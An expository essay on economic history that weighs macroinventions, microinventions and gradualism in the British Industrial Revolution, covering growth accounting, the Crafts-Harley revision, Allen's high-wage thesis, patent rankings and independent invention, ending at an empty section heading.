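# Macroinventions, General Purpose Technologies and Gradualism in Economic History

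## What do economic historians disagree about?

Economic historians disagree about how new technology changes an economy. Some see breakthroughs that transform production within a generation or two, while gradualists see many small improvements that spread slowly and take decades to show in national output. Much of the debate is about the British Industrial Revolution, the changes in Britain's industry and society between about 1760 and 1830. In 1769 James Watt patented the separate condenser, which greatly reduced the coal a steam engine burned, and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule and Henry Cort's method of refining iron with coal followed by 1784. Measured growth did not keep pace with these inventions. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2020) estimated that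 British output per worker was only about 16 per cent higher in 1820 than in 1770, a gain of roughly 0.3 per cent a year.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr uses "macroinvention" for an invention based on a radical new idea without clear precedent, and "microinvention" for a small step that improves, adapts or streamlines an existing technique. A general purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Steam, electricity and information technology are the usual examples.

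### Three meanings of "sudden"

When historians call a technological change sudden, they may mean any of three things. An invention is sudden in origin if the idea behind it had no precursors. It is sudden in performance if it worked far better than what people used before. It is sudden in effect if the economy changed quickly as a result.

Claims about an invention's origin, its performance and its effect on the economy are separate, and none implies the others. Watt's engine at first did roughly twice as much pumping per bushel of coal as the best engines of the older type, according to figures in Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. This was a large jump in performance, but the effect on the economy was slow. Steam did not draw level with water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, as Crafts (2003) pointed out in *Steam as a General Purpose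 Technology*. Later sections test the three claims separately because each depends on different evidence. Patents and histories of inventors provide evidence about origin, engine records and prices about performance, and national accounts about effect. The dispute over the pace of the Industrial Revolution is mostly about effect.

### Growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and equipment yield more than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth captures the second possibility. Nobody observes TFP growth directly. Economists obtain it by subtraction, using the growth accounting equation:

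growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Using income shares as weights assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output.

Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimates are a convenient example. For 1801–1830, Feinstein had output growing at 2.7 per cent a year and both capital and labour at 1.4 per cent, with α at one half. Capital and labour each contribute 0.7 percentage points, which leaves 1.3 per cent a year as TFP growth. Since capital and labour grew at the same rate, capital per worker did not change. Capital deepening therefore added nothing, and labour productivity also grew at 1.3 per cent.

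TFP is a residual, so any errors in the output and input figures affect it. It is also an imperfect measure of technology, because better organisation can raise it without any new machine, and part of a new machine's contribution is counted as capital deepening instead.

### The older view and the revision

Feinstein's 1.3 per cent fitted the picture of rapid change that most historians accepted in the 1950s and 1960s. T. S. Ashton, whose short history of the period appeared in 1948, is remembered for quoting a schoolboy's definition of it as "a wave of gadgets" sweeping over England, and wrote that innovations in farming, transport, manufacture, trade and finance surged up with unusual suddenness. In 1969 David Landes described a marked acceleration of technical progress across a wide range of industries, but also judged, in a passage Nuvolari quotes, that "small anonymous gains" probably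 mattered more than great inventions in the long run. A historian can therefore hold that the economy changed fast and still credit most of the change to microinventions.

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates of national income seemed to confirm the surge. They put growth of income per head at 0.52 per cent a year in 1760–1800 and 1.61 per cent in 1800–1830. Feinstein relied on these estimates. From the late 1970s Crafts and C. Knick Harley, working independently at first, concluded that the figures were too high, and they restated their joint case in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). The error arose partly because Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes for benchmark years into real output. An index that understates prices at the end of a period, relative to its start, overstates the growth in between.

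Repeating Feinstein's calculation with modern data shows how much the revision matters for TFP. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts output growth in 1800–1830 at 1.62 per cent a year, capital growth at 1.59 and growth in hours worked at 1.33, with α at 0.4. The inputs contribute 1.43 percentage points, almost the same as in Feinstein's calculation, which leaves 0.19 for TFP. Nearly all of the fall in TFP growth from 1.3 to 0.19 per cent therefore comes from the lower output figure.

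| Estimate | Period | Output growth (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, 1981 | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Crafts, 2003 paper | 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Crafts, 2019 paper | 1800–1830 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| Crafts, 2020 paper | 1800–1830 | 1.6 | 0.38 |

The revision of annual total factor productivity (TFP) growth is usually summarised as a fall from Feinstein's 1.3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but these figures cover periods of different length. The revision still holds for 1800–1830 alone, for which one later estimate is below 0.3 per cent and the other, from 2020, is above it. The 2020 estimate is higher largely because Crafts counts land as a separate input, and the supply of land hardly grew. In the 2019 series, TFP growth reaches Feinstein's rate in 1856–1873, at 1.34 per cent a year, about a century after Watt's patent.

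Income data provide a partial check on these numbers. If output grows faster than inputs, the difference must go to someone as higher wages, profits or rents, so a weighted average of the growth in those payments should equal TFP growth. Crafts made this calculation too and got 0.54 per cent a year for 1800–1830. The gap between 0.54 and 0.38 is a fair indication of how rough the data are. Both figures are well below 1.3 per cent, a rate that would have allowed much faster wage growth than anyone has found in that dataset.

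### How fast industries can sit inside a slow economy

Crafts and Harley accepted that some industries changed dramatically, but argued that these were too few and too small to have much effect on total growth. Cotton output grew at 1.37 per cent a year in 1700–1760 and 7.57 per cent in 1760–1800. Growth in iron output rose from 0.60 to 4.10 per cent over the same periods, while growth in linen rose only from 1.25 to 1.44 per cent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers.

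Mokyr worked through the simple arithmetic behind this in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*. In his example, a modern sector produces 10 per cent of output and grows at 4 per cent a year, while a traditional sector produces the rest and grows at 1 per cent. Total output grows at 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 per cent. After thirty years the modern sector's share has reached only 21 per cent. The two sectors become equal in size after seventy-four years, and by then total growth is 2.5 per cent. Growth accelerates only because the modern sector's share rises, since each sector's own growth rate stays constant. On these numbers, a revolution in cotton and iron that began in the 1760s would show clearly in national output around 1830 or 1840, roughly when it does.

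Slow aggregate growth is strong evidence against a sudden change in the whole economy, but only weak evidence against sudden changes in particular industries.

Harley added a reason why even the cotton industry's success raised British incomes less than one might expect. Britain produced so much cloth that its price collapsed. According to Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, a standard piece of printing calico cost about a fifth as much relative to other goods by the late 1820s as it had in the early 1780s. Foreign as well as British buyers gained from the lower price, and each bale of exports paid for fewer imports than before.

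### The case for broader change

The most sweeping reply came from Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, two historians of industry. Their paper *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990) attacked both the figures and Crafts's use of them.

Berg and Hudson had many grounds for questioning the figures. The estimates of how many people worked in each sector came largely from burial records, which seldom give an occupation for women or children, and the error for broad groups could be as high as 60 per cent. The output series left out food processing, distilling, coachmaking, chemicals and engineering, among others. Crafts had no direct evidence for much of the service sector, so he had to assume a growth rate. Berg and Hudson thought the net result was an underestimate of productivity growth. That is plausible for the missing industries but less clear for the missing workers. If the labour of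 women and children grew faster than that of men, as they believed, a full count would raise measured input growth and lower measured TFP growth, unless the output of those workers was missing too.

They also rejected the division into a modern and a traditional sector. Cotton masters spun yarn in steam-powered factories and sent it out to handloom weavers in cottages, often for decades. Yorkshire wool artisans jointly built mills for certain processes. In Birmingham's metal trades, much innovation was in new products and cheap alloys that needed no powered machinery. The boundary between the sectors is blurred, but the weighted-average arithmetic does not require a sharp one. Mokyr noted that the result would be the same with many sectors along a continuum.

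Their better argument, to my mind's eye of the evidence, concerns what a national average leaves out.

Historians can learn little from the growth rate of British GDP about whether life and work changed abruptly in particular districts. British wool cloth output rose by a modest-looking 150 per cent over the whole eighteenth century, but Yorkshire's share of it went from about 20 to about 60 per cent. This implies that Yorkshire's own production rose more than sevenfold while the rest of the country's grew by a quarter. Credit, marketing and the kinds of cloth changed too. GDP growth also doesn't show changes in child labour. The early spinning jenny had a horizontal wheel that suited children of nine to twelve best, and employers tried out new machines and new work discipline on women and children first.

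Javier Cuenca Esteban made a narrower objection, arguing that cotton prices fell faster than Crafts and Harley had assumed, so real cotton output grew faster. His series raises the growth of industrial production in the late eighteenth century to 2.61 per cent a year, and GDP growth in 1760–1801 from 1 per cent a year to about 1.4 per cent. Since population grew by some 40 per cent over those four decades, the revision raises the total increase in output per head from about 6 per cent to about 25 per cent. Crafts and Harley disputed the price series and replied that it implied an implausibly large cotton industry in 1770.

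### Temin's trade test

In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), Peter Temin tested whether technical progress was broad or narrow using evidence from trade, which did not depend on the disputed output series. The model, which the essay *The Book of T* sets out step by step, has two countries, Britain and the rest of the world, and one input, labour. Britain exports a good when its workers' productivity advantage in making that good exceeds the ratio of British to foreign wages. If British wages are one and a half times foreign wages, Britain exports only the goods its workers make more than one and a half times as productively as foreign workers.

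If productivity rises only in cotton and iron, demand for those goods raises British wages, and British soap or glass, which still takes as much labour to make, becomes too expensive to sell abroad. Britain should then export fewer kinds of manufactures and import the rest. If productivity rises across most industries, the range of exports should widen.

Temin found in Ralph Davis's trade figures that Britain around 1850 exported linens worth £4.7 million, more than £5 million of miscellaneous metal goods, and beer, glass, soap, candles, hats, books and parasols. Imports were overwhelmingly food and raw materials. Temin concluded that the other industries could not have been as stagnant as Crafts and Harley supposed.

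The weak point in Temin's argument against narrow progress is that his model has a single input. Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, built a larger model in which farming runs into diminishing returns. A growing population then needs imported food, which the country must pay for with exports. In their simulations, this need encouraged exports in general, even when productivity growth was concentrated in a few sectors. The long list of exports is therefore compatible with either broad or narrow progress and does not refute the narrow view. But their result does not show that soap-makers and glass-makers failed to improve, and Mokyr points to scattered evidence from industry histories that some of them did improve.

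### Where the dispute over the figures stands

Economic historians now largely accept the revised view that aggregate growth was slower than once thought. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published new annual estimates of GDP, built up from the output of individual sectors, that put growth in 1800–1830 slightly below Crafts and Harley's figure. Harley wrote in 2019 that the reinterpretation, with some improvements, had become part of the consensus. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* notes that estimates of British income in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. If growth up to then was slower, Britain must already have been richer in 1760 than historians used to think.

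Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, looked for breaks in the trend of GDP per person. They found no growth before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity while allowing for the effect of population on wages, and dated the start of sustained growth to 1600. They estimated that productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. The later rate, about 0.5 per cent a year, is a real acceleration but still well under half of Feinstein's figure.

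The productivity estimates are unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal place. Crafts himself considers the data on working hours unreliable, and in an alternative series by Hans-Joachim Voth, hours rise so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen. It is also unclear how far progress extended beyond cotton, iron and transport, because no one has good records of output and inputs for most of the smaller trades.

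An economy can be changing in unusual ways even when its growth rate is low. British population growth rose from about 0.36 per cent a year in 1700–1770 to 1.13 per cent in 1770–1820. Crafts estimates that the pre-industrial economy could support a little under 0.5 per cent without a fall in wages, and that the extra people would have cut real wages in such an economy by about a quarter by 1820. Real earnings instead rose by about 12 per cent.

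## Are macroinventions a distinct kind of invention?

Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that some inventions had no clear precedent, which is compatible with slow growth in the whole economy. According to *Beyond the Margin*, a review of the book in *Reason* magazine, he counted the printing press and the gravity-driven clock as macroinventions, but the telephone and the light bulb as microinventions. The telephone is a microinvention despite its large effect on daily life because Mokyr's distinction concerns where an invention comes from, and he thought routine research and development could account for the telephone but not for the printing press.

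Mokyr's larger claim, as Nuvolari (2026) summarises it in *Innovation as economic history*, was that different processes produce the two kinds of invention. In his view, macroinventions usually come from lucky discoveries, so prices and profits have little influence on when they appear. Microinventions build on one another, respond to markets, and produce most of the steady gain in productivity. If this is right, economic historians can hope to explain why Britain improved its new machines so quickly, but not why somebody thought of them.

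In Mokyr's account, macroinventions alone did not bring growth. Medieval Europe invented the mechanical clock, spectacles and movable type, yet Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, doubted that such inventions had much effect on total output. People knew too little about why their techniques worked, which made improving them slow and costly.

The distinction resembles one that Thomas Kuhn drew for science in 1962. He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework that defines which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Occasionally a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Edward Constant applied this idea to technology in 1973, writing about the turbojet, and Giovanni Dosi did so in 1982. In their terms, a microinvention solves a problem within the engineers' existing framework, while a macroinvention starts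 a new one. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field 1994) describes the same pattern in single industries, whose methods may hardly change for decades or even centuries until a breakthrough overturns them.

Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of growth through creative destruction. Reassessing Mokyr's work after the award, Nuvolari stresses that Mokyr attributed Britain's lead to its skill at improving and adapting macroinventions, never to a greater supply of them. In this account, the typical figure of the age is the engineer John Smeaton, who tested scale models of water-wheels to find which design worked best, whether or not he could explain why.

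### Allen's alternative: high wages and cheap coal

The main rival theory comes from the economic historian Robert Allen. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, a lecture based on a 2009 book, Allen (2010) argued that the ideas behind the famous inventions were often "banal". In his view, the hard part was turning them into working machines, which cost so much that nobody would attempt it without the prospect of a profit.

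Britain offered that prospect because its labour was expensive and its coal cheap. In the eighteenth century, labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times the cost of bare subsistence, while those in much of Asia and much of central and southern Europe earned little more than subsistence. A machine that replaced labour with capital and coal could therefore be profitable in Britain but lose money elsewhere. With a spinning jenny, a woman could spin a pound of coarse cotton yarn in a couple of hours instead of a day, but the jenny cost far more than a spinning wheel. Britain had over 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790. In Allen's theory, microinventions then reduced the use of every input until the machines were profitable in low-wage countries too.

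Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, reworked Allen's figures for the profit on a spinning jenny. A jenny cost 840 pence in England. Allen assumed that it tripled a spinner's output and ran for 40 per cent of the day on 250 days a year. It therefore saved 250 × 0.4 × (1 − 1/3), or about 67 days of work a year, worth 419 pence at the English wage of 6.25 pence a day. After 84 pence for maintenance, the owner gained 335 pence a year for the ten years the machine lasted, a return of 38 per cent. In France, a jenny cost 1,450 pence and the wage was only 4.66 pence a day, so the return was 2.5 per cent. Allen assumed that buyers would require at least 15 per cent.

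Crafts then changed one price at a time:

| Return on a jenny, about 1780 | At the English price of a jenny | At the French price of a jenny |
|---|---|---|
| At English wages | 38% | 13.5% |
| At French wages | 24% | 2.5% |

The jenny would have been profitable at French wages if French spinners could have bought it at the English price. Low wages were therefore not enough to keep it out of France. The results also depend on the assumed working time. If a jenny runs for half the day on 300 days a year, even the French return rises to 18 per cent.

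High wages may have been necessary for the jenny, but the same calculation shows that they cannot explain its timing. In England a jenny would have been profitable at any wage above 3.75 pence a day, and on Allen's own data English wages had been high enough since 1650. James Hargreaves invented the jenny more than a century later. A jenny would also have returned almost 30 per cent in Philadelphia, but nobody invented it there, perhaps because the American market was too small to repay the cost of development. Allen accepts that supply mattered as well, and points to the spread of literacy and to the skill of British watchmakers in cutting accurate gears.

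Part of the disagreement is about what "macroinvention" means. Crafts divides invention into an idea, the development that makes it commercially usable, and later improvement. Mokyr uses "macroinvention" for the idea alone and counts development as microinvention, whereas Allen counts the idea and its development together as the macroinvention. Both can therefore accept that development responds to profit. They still differ on why development succeeded in Britain. Allen emphasises wages and fuel prices, while Mokyr emphasises the spread of useful knowledge and mechanical skill.

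Crafts had earlier put more weight on chance. In a 1977 paper, which Mokyr later described as "written only partly tongue in cheek", Crafts suggested that luck could account for much of Britain's lead over France. In his account, incentives and scientific knowledge affected how inventors searched, but the outcome of a search was random. A historian who looks for something special about Britain to explain its success may therefore be trying to explain a chance result. In 1995 Crafts wrote that the search for socio-economic explanations of macroinventions was "likely to be a fruitless pursuit".

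### Ranking 13,070 patents

These theories rested mostly on the histories of particular inventions and inventors. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, tested them on all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. A simple count of patents gives Watt's condenser the same weight as a trivial gadget, so they needed a measure of importance, and they combined three:

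- how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned the patent, according to an index that the patent official Bennet Woodcroft published in 1862;
- how many of ten modern reference books on the history of technology mention the patent;
- how many of nine biographical dictionaries and similar lists mention the inventor.

Each measure has faults that the others can correct. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which sped up weaving, has only one reference in Woodcroft's index but appears in all ten modern books. Jonathan Hulls's steamboat of 1736 has nine references in Woodcroft but appears in none of the books. Nuvolari and colleagues adjusted each score for decade and industry, because some periods and trades attracted more writing than others. They then used a statistical model that treats the three adjusted scores as imperfect indicators of one hidden quality, and ranked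 the patents by the model's estimates of that quality.

They defined the top 0.5 per cent, about 65 patents, as macroinventions and the rest as microinventions. Watt's condenser ranks first, followed by Charles Wheatstone's telegraph and Arkwright's water frame. The ranking passes some basic checks. Patents disputed in court rank higher than average, and patents for perpetual motion machines rank lower.

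### Did macroinventions arrive at random?

If macroinventions are lucky discoveries, one should make the next neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call a series of independent arrivals of this sort a Poisson process. When arrivals average μ a year, the probability of exactly k in a given year is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

When arrivals are random, some years have two or three by chance and many have none. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts (how much they differ from year to year) equals their mean, μ. If the variance is larger, the counts are overdispersed, with more crowded years and more empty ones than independent arrivals would produce. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by setting the variance at μ(1 + αμ). It reduces to the Poisson distribution when α is zero, so the test is whether α is reliably above zero.

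The working-paper version, Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2020), in *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, lists all 65 patents with their dates. Over 151 years they average 0.43 a year, and their yearly counts are close to what a Poisson process with that average would give:

| Macroinventions in a year | Actual number of years | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98.2 |
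| 1 | 38 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 1.5 |

Formal tests led to the same conclusion. Nuvolari and colleagues could not distinguish α from zero for macroinventions. For microinventions, α was about 0.06 and clearly different from zero, and years with many microinventions tended to follow one another even after allowing for the rising trend in patenting. Microinventions also moved with GDP, while macroinventions had no significant link to it. Nuvolari and colleagues took these results as support for Mokyr's view that luck played a large part in macroinventions and that economic conditions influenced microinventions.

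However, random timing is weak evidence of luck, because independent arrivals can have ordinary economic causes. If many inventors work separately on costly projects in the hope of profit, as Allen supposes, and each has a small chance of success in any year, their successes will also follow a Poisson process. Higher wages could double the number of projects, and so the rate of success, and the arrivals would still be independent. Whether several people made the same invention separately is better evidence about luck than the spacing of patent dates.

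The test also has very little power to detect clustering among so few patents. At about 86 microinventions a year, an α of 0.06 makes the variance about six times the mean. At 0.43 macroinventions a year, the same α puts the variance only about 2.5 per cent above the mean. Over 151 years, chance alone would typically move the ratio of variance to mean by more than 10 per cent. Macroinventions could therefore have the same clustering parameter as microinventions, and the test would almost certainly fail to detect the clustering.

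The rate of macroinventions also changed over time. Nuvolari and colleagues describe it as constant, but their own estimates reject this. When their model assumes a constant rate, the unexplained variation is strongly correlated over time. The correlation loses significance only when they let the rate rise and then fall. Their fitted curve begins at roughly one macroinvention every forty years in 1700, reaches about three every four years soon after 1800, and then declines. The list contains six patents from the 58 years up to 1757 and ten from the eight years 1781–1788.

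"No clustering" therefore means no detectable bunching around a trend that rises about thirtyfold. That rise is the "wave of gadgets" described by Ashton's schoolboy. Economic conditions may well have contributed to it, and the test cannot rule this out because it takes the trend as given. Longer series are needed to test whether major innovations cluster over several decades.

They also found that over half of the macroinventions, but only 16 per cent of the microinventions, had appeared by 1800. This fits Mokyr's idea that a breakthrough makes many later improvements possible. But the method could also produce some of this pattern, because the number of patents grew enormously after 1800, while reference books have room for only so many great inventions from each generation.

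### Labour-saving machines and their inventors

The patents also provide evidence on Allen's claim that macroinventions saved labour. Patentees seldom stated this aim, perhaps because saving labour was unpopular, and only one of the 34 macroinventions from before 1800 had a patent that did. Nuvolari and colleagues therefore looked at what the inventions did, using a method that the historian Christine MacLeod had applied to 2,240 patents from 1660–1799. They classed 38 per cent of the macroinventions as labour-saving, compared with 15 per cent of all patents in MacLeod's study. With only 34 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 55 per cent, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. About half of the macroinventions were machines, compared with just over a fifth of the microinventions.

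This supports Allen's description of macroinventions better than his explanation, because it doesn't show that high wages led anyone to invent the machines. Crafts reports Mokyr's objection that firms try to cut all costs, not just wages, and that relative prices can at most influence the direction of invention, not the amount. The method may also favour famous machines, because MacLeod counted only those that people at the time recognised as labour-saving. Allen's claim that microinventions saved all inputs alike does not hold for cotton, where Crafts found that improvements continued to save labour in particular.

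The patent evidence does not support Allen's further suggestion that macroinventions came mostly from outsiders, people whose occupation had nothing to do with the trade they changed. Within the same industry and decade, a patent held by an engineer had about three times the odds of being a macroinvention. For outsiders the odds were about 1.4 times as high, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

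The result for engineers also fits poorly with a theory of pure luck. Nuvolari and colleagues propose a compromise in which wages and prices influenced where inventors looked, engineering skill helped them search well, and luck affected who succeeded. Watt, for instance, suddenly thought of the condenser on a Sunday walk, but turning the idea into a satisfactory engine took over ten years of experiments. The compromise is reasonable, and Nuvolari still held a version of it in 2026, but it would be compatible with almost any pattern in the patents.

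### Fame, novelty and economic effect

A more basic difficulty is that the index measures fame, while Mokyr defined macroinventions by the novelty of the idea. Two of its three parts depend on what later historians and compilers chose to include. The nine lists of inventors include one by Allen and another that Mokyr helped compile, so the test of their theories relies partly on their own selections.

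Every patent by the same person also gets the same score for the inventor's fame, which favours inventors with many patents. The engineer Joseph Bramah accounts for seven of the 65 macroinventions. One of them, a beer pump, ranks above Portland cement. The list also includes Wheatstone's concertina and the lawnmower. Most of these inventions, however good they may have been, are hard to see as the start of a new technological paradigm.

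The 0.5 per cent cut-off is a matter of judgement. Nuvolari and colleagues chose it because the scores fall steeply among the highest-ranked patents, and they obtained similar results on timing with the top 100 patents and the top 1 per cent. But Mokyr's examples fall on both sides of the cut-off. Samuel Clegg's gasometer, part of the system that made gas lighting possible, ranks 69th, and Charles Tennant's bleaching powder ranks 102nd. A continuous scale can show that a few patents were far more important than the rest, but not that they were of a different kind. The evidence so far is stronger for a difference of degree.

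Some of the best candidates, including Crompton's mule, the air balloon and Henry Maudslay's lathe, are missing because nobody patented them in England. Even a few omissions matter in a group of 65, though inventors probably patented a larger share of great inventions than of ordinary ones. One estimate is that inventors patented 11 per cent of all innovations, whereas studies of notable British inventors find that 60 to 80 per cent of them took out patents.

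Radically novel inventions can also have little economic effect. John Barber patented a gas turbine in 1791, and Robert Stirling a hot-air engine in 1816. Both fit Mokyr's definition well and are on the list of 65, but neither had much economic effect before 1850, partly because the technology of the time was not good enough to exploit them. Cornelius Whitehouse's process for making iron tubes was a great commercial success and made gas pipes cheap, but it appears in none of the ten modern reference books and is not on the list. A ranking by novelty would therefore differ from a ranking by economic effect, and an index based on fame mixes the two.

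## Would the great inventions have appeared without their inventors?

Cases in which several people independently made the same invention at about the same time can help show whether an invention depended on its inventor, which a ranking of patents cannot. If such cases are common, losing any one inventor would usually have mattered little. They are also some evidence against Mokyr's claim that macroinventions lack precedent, since several people are unlikely to reach the same idea at about the same time unless they are building on earlier work.

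### The lists

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men, for example, had claims to the steamboat. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it.

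Robert Merton, another sociologist, counted more than 260 such "multiples" in 1961. He argued that they are the normal case and that "singletons", discoveries made only once, are the ones that need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton saw singletons as discoveries that others would also have made if one person had not succeeded early. Merton cited scientists' anxiety about priority as part of his evidence, because people hurry to publish only if they expect rivals.

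The legal scholar Mark Lemley used the same idea to question the theory behind patents, which assumes that inventions beyond the ability of ordinary engineers would not appear without a reward. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) reviewed the histories of famous inventions, 33 by Lemley's count, and found rivals or close forerunners for nearly all of them. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The US Supreme Court accepted that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had devised the telegraph too close together for any of them to have borrowed from the others. Most of Lemley's exceptions were accidents, such as penicillin and vulcanised rubber. The main deliberate exception was the photocopier, which Chester Carlson developed decades before anyone else built anything similar.

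Lemley chose his cases because they were famous, and he counted both simultaneous invention and gradual improvement on earlier work as evidence for his thesis. But an inventor can build gradually on earlier work without anyone else making the same invention at the same time. The Wright brothers borrowed the fixed wing, the tail and much else, but Lemley names nobody who matched their method of control, which warped the wings and turned the rudder with a single cable. He concedes that the laser is a doubtful case too, because the rival claimants had worked together at Columbia University.

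### What counts as the same invention?

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a class of inventions with its members. Two people may both invent "a steam turbine" but build different machines. Carl Gustaf de Laval's turbine of 1882 drove a single wheel at enormous speed, while Charles Parsons's of 1884 let the steam expand through many stages, which suited it much better to generating electricity. The two count as a multiple if both are classed simply as steam turbines, but a power station could not simply have replaced one with the other. Schmookler nevertheless thought that demand, rather than lone genius, prompted inventions, and he attributed the timing of the car more to economic and social change than to technology.

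John Howells and Ron Katznelson made a stricter version of this objection against Lemley. They checked four of the 33 cases and found fault with all four. In *Rebuttal Finale*, published by the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011), they pointed out that the courts had upheld James Watt's patent on the separate condenser against earlier patents. His invention was therefore legally distinct from the earlier ones, even if others were working "along similar lines". In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) answered that his critics had not disputed the cases of the telegraph, the telephone and the computer. Howells and Katznelson replied that four errors in four cases discredited the other 29, which would follow only if the four were typical.

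Neither patent claims nor Lemley's measure quite fits the question of what would have happened without the inventor. A mine owner who could not get Watt's engine would have wanted another that saved as much coal, even if the two were legally distinct, so patent claims are too narrow. Lemley's measure is too broad, because people who experiment along similar lines may all fail.

It is also hard to establish that inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had examined a sample of Goodyear's product, so without Goodyear there might have been no Hancock process either.

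### How common are multiples?

Even with better definitions, the lists could not show what share of inventions were made independently by several people, because they leave out inventions that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that do give a rate.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians by Warren Hagstrom, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein structure in a shared database before publication, so duplicates are visible even when one team publishes first.

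The evidence on patents comes from a peculiarity of American law, which until 2013 gave a patent to the first person to invent rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compared these with the 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, an earlier period because a decision usually took a few years.

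In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter (2025) looked instead at great inventions. He selected about 190 from 1800–1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rivals to each. He classified the rival efforts as workable descriptions, serious attempts, or successes and near-successes, and tried to exclude copies. He found a rival of some kind for 105 of the inventions, including 72 for which a rival succeeded or came close.

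| Source | What it covers | Share with more than one inventor or discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists' projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | 0.02% |
| Potter | Historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% with rival successes or near-successes |

The figure for interferences certainly understates duplicated effort, since it leaves out everyone who gave up or never applied for a patent. But even if it included only one duplicate in a hundred, the true rate would be just 2 per cent. Potter's figure depends on many judgement calls, and nearly succeeding is not the same as succeeding. Still, classification errors could hardly explain a gap this wide.

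Michaël Bikard's work on "idea twins" provides a large sample of multiples but does not show how common they are. Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis, a sign that both report the same finding, and identified 10,927 pairs. The method works only for papers with enough citations and accessible citing articles, and nobody knows how many of PubMed's 29.3 million papers qualify. It also relies on scientists' custom of sharing credit, which has no equivalent for technological inventions, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article on the method.

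Importance probably explains much of the difference between ordinary patents and famous inventions, because promising problems attract more people. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations on average over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy used a simple calculation to show how much such differences matter. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is p in each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰. This is between 54 and 67 per cent if p is 2 to 3 per cent, but only 12 per cent if p is 10 per cent. The average wait for somebody else to make the discovery is 1/p years, or 33 to 50 years in the first case and ten in the second.

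So most patents and papers had no one else close to producing the same result, while many great inventions did. Even so, Potter found no second success for 118 inventions in his sample. Merton would have called these forestalled multiples, and some evidence supports him. When the US patent office began to publish applications after eighteen months rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Some inventors evidently do stop, or change direction, when they learn of a rival. The effect is modest, though, and it would be rash to assume that every lone inventor had an unrecorded competitor.

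The First World War largely cut scientists on the two sides off from each other's journals and conferences, and the titles of their papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable, both groups should have kept making much the same ones. But titles reveal topics rather than particular findings, and governments at war may have steered research differently, so the result is only mild evidence against inevitability.

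### Could chance alone produce multiples?

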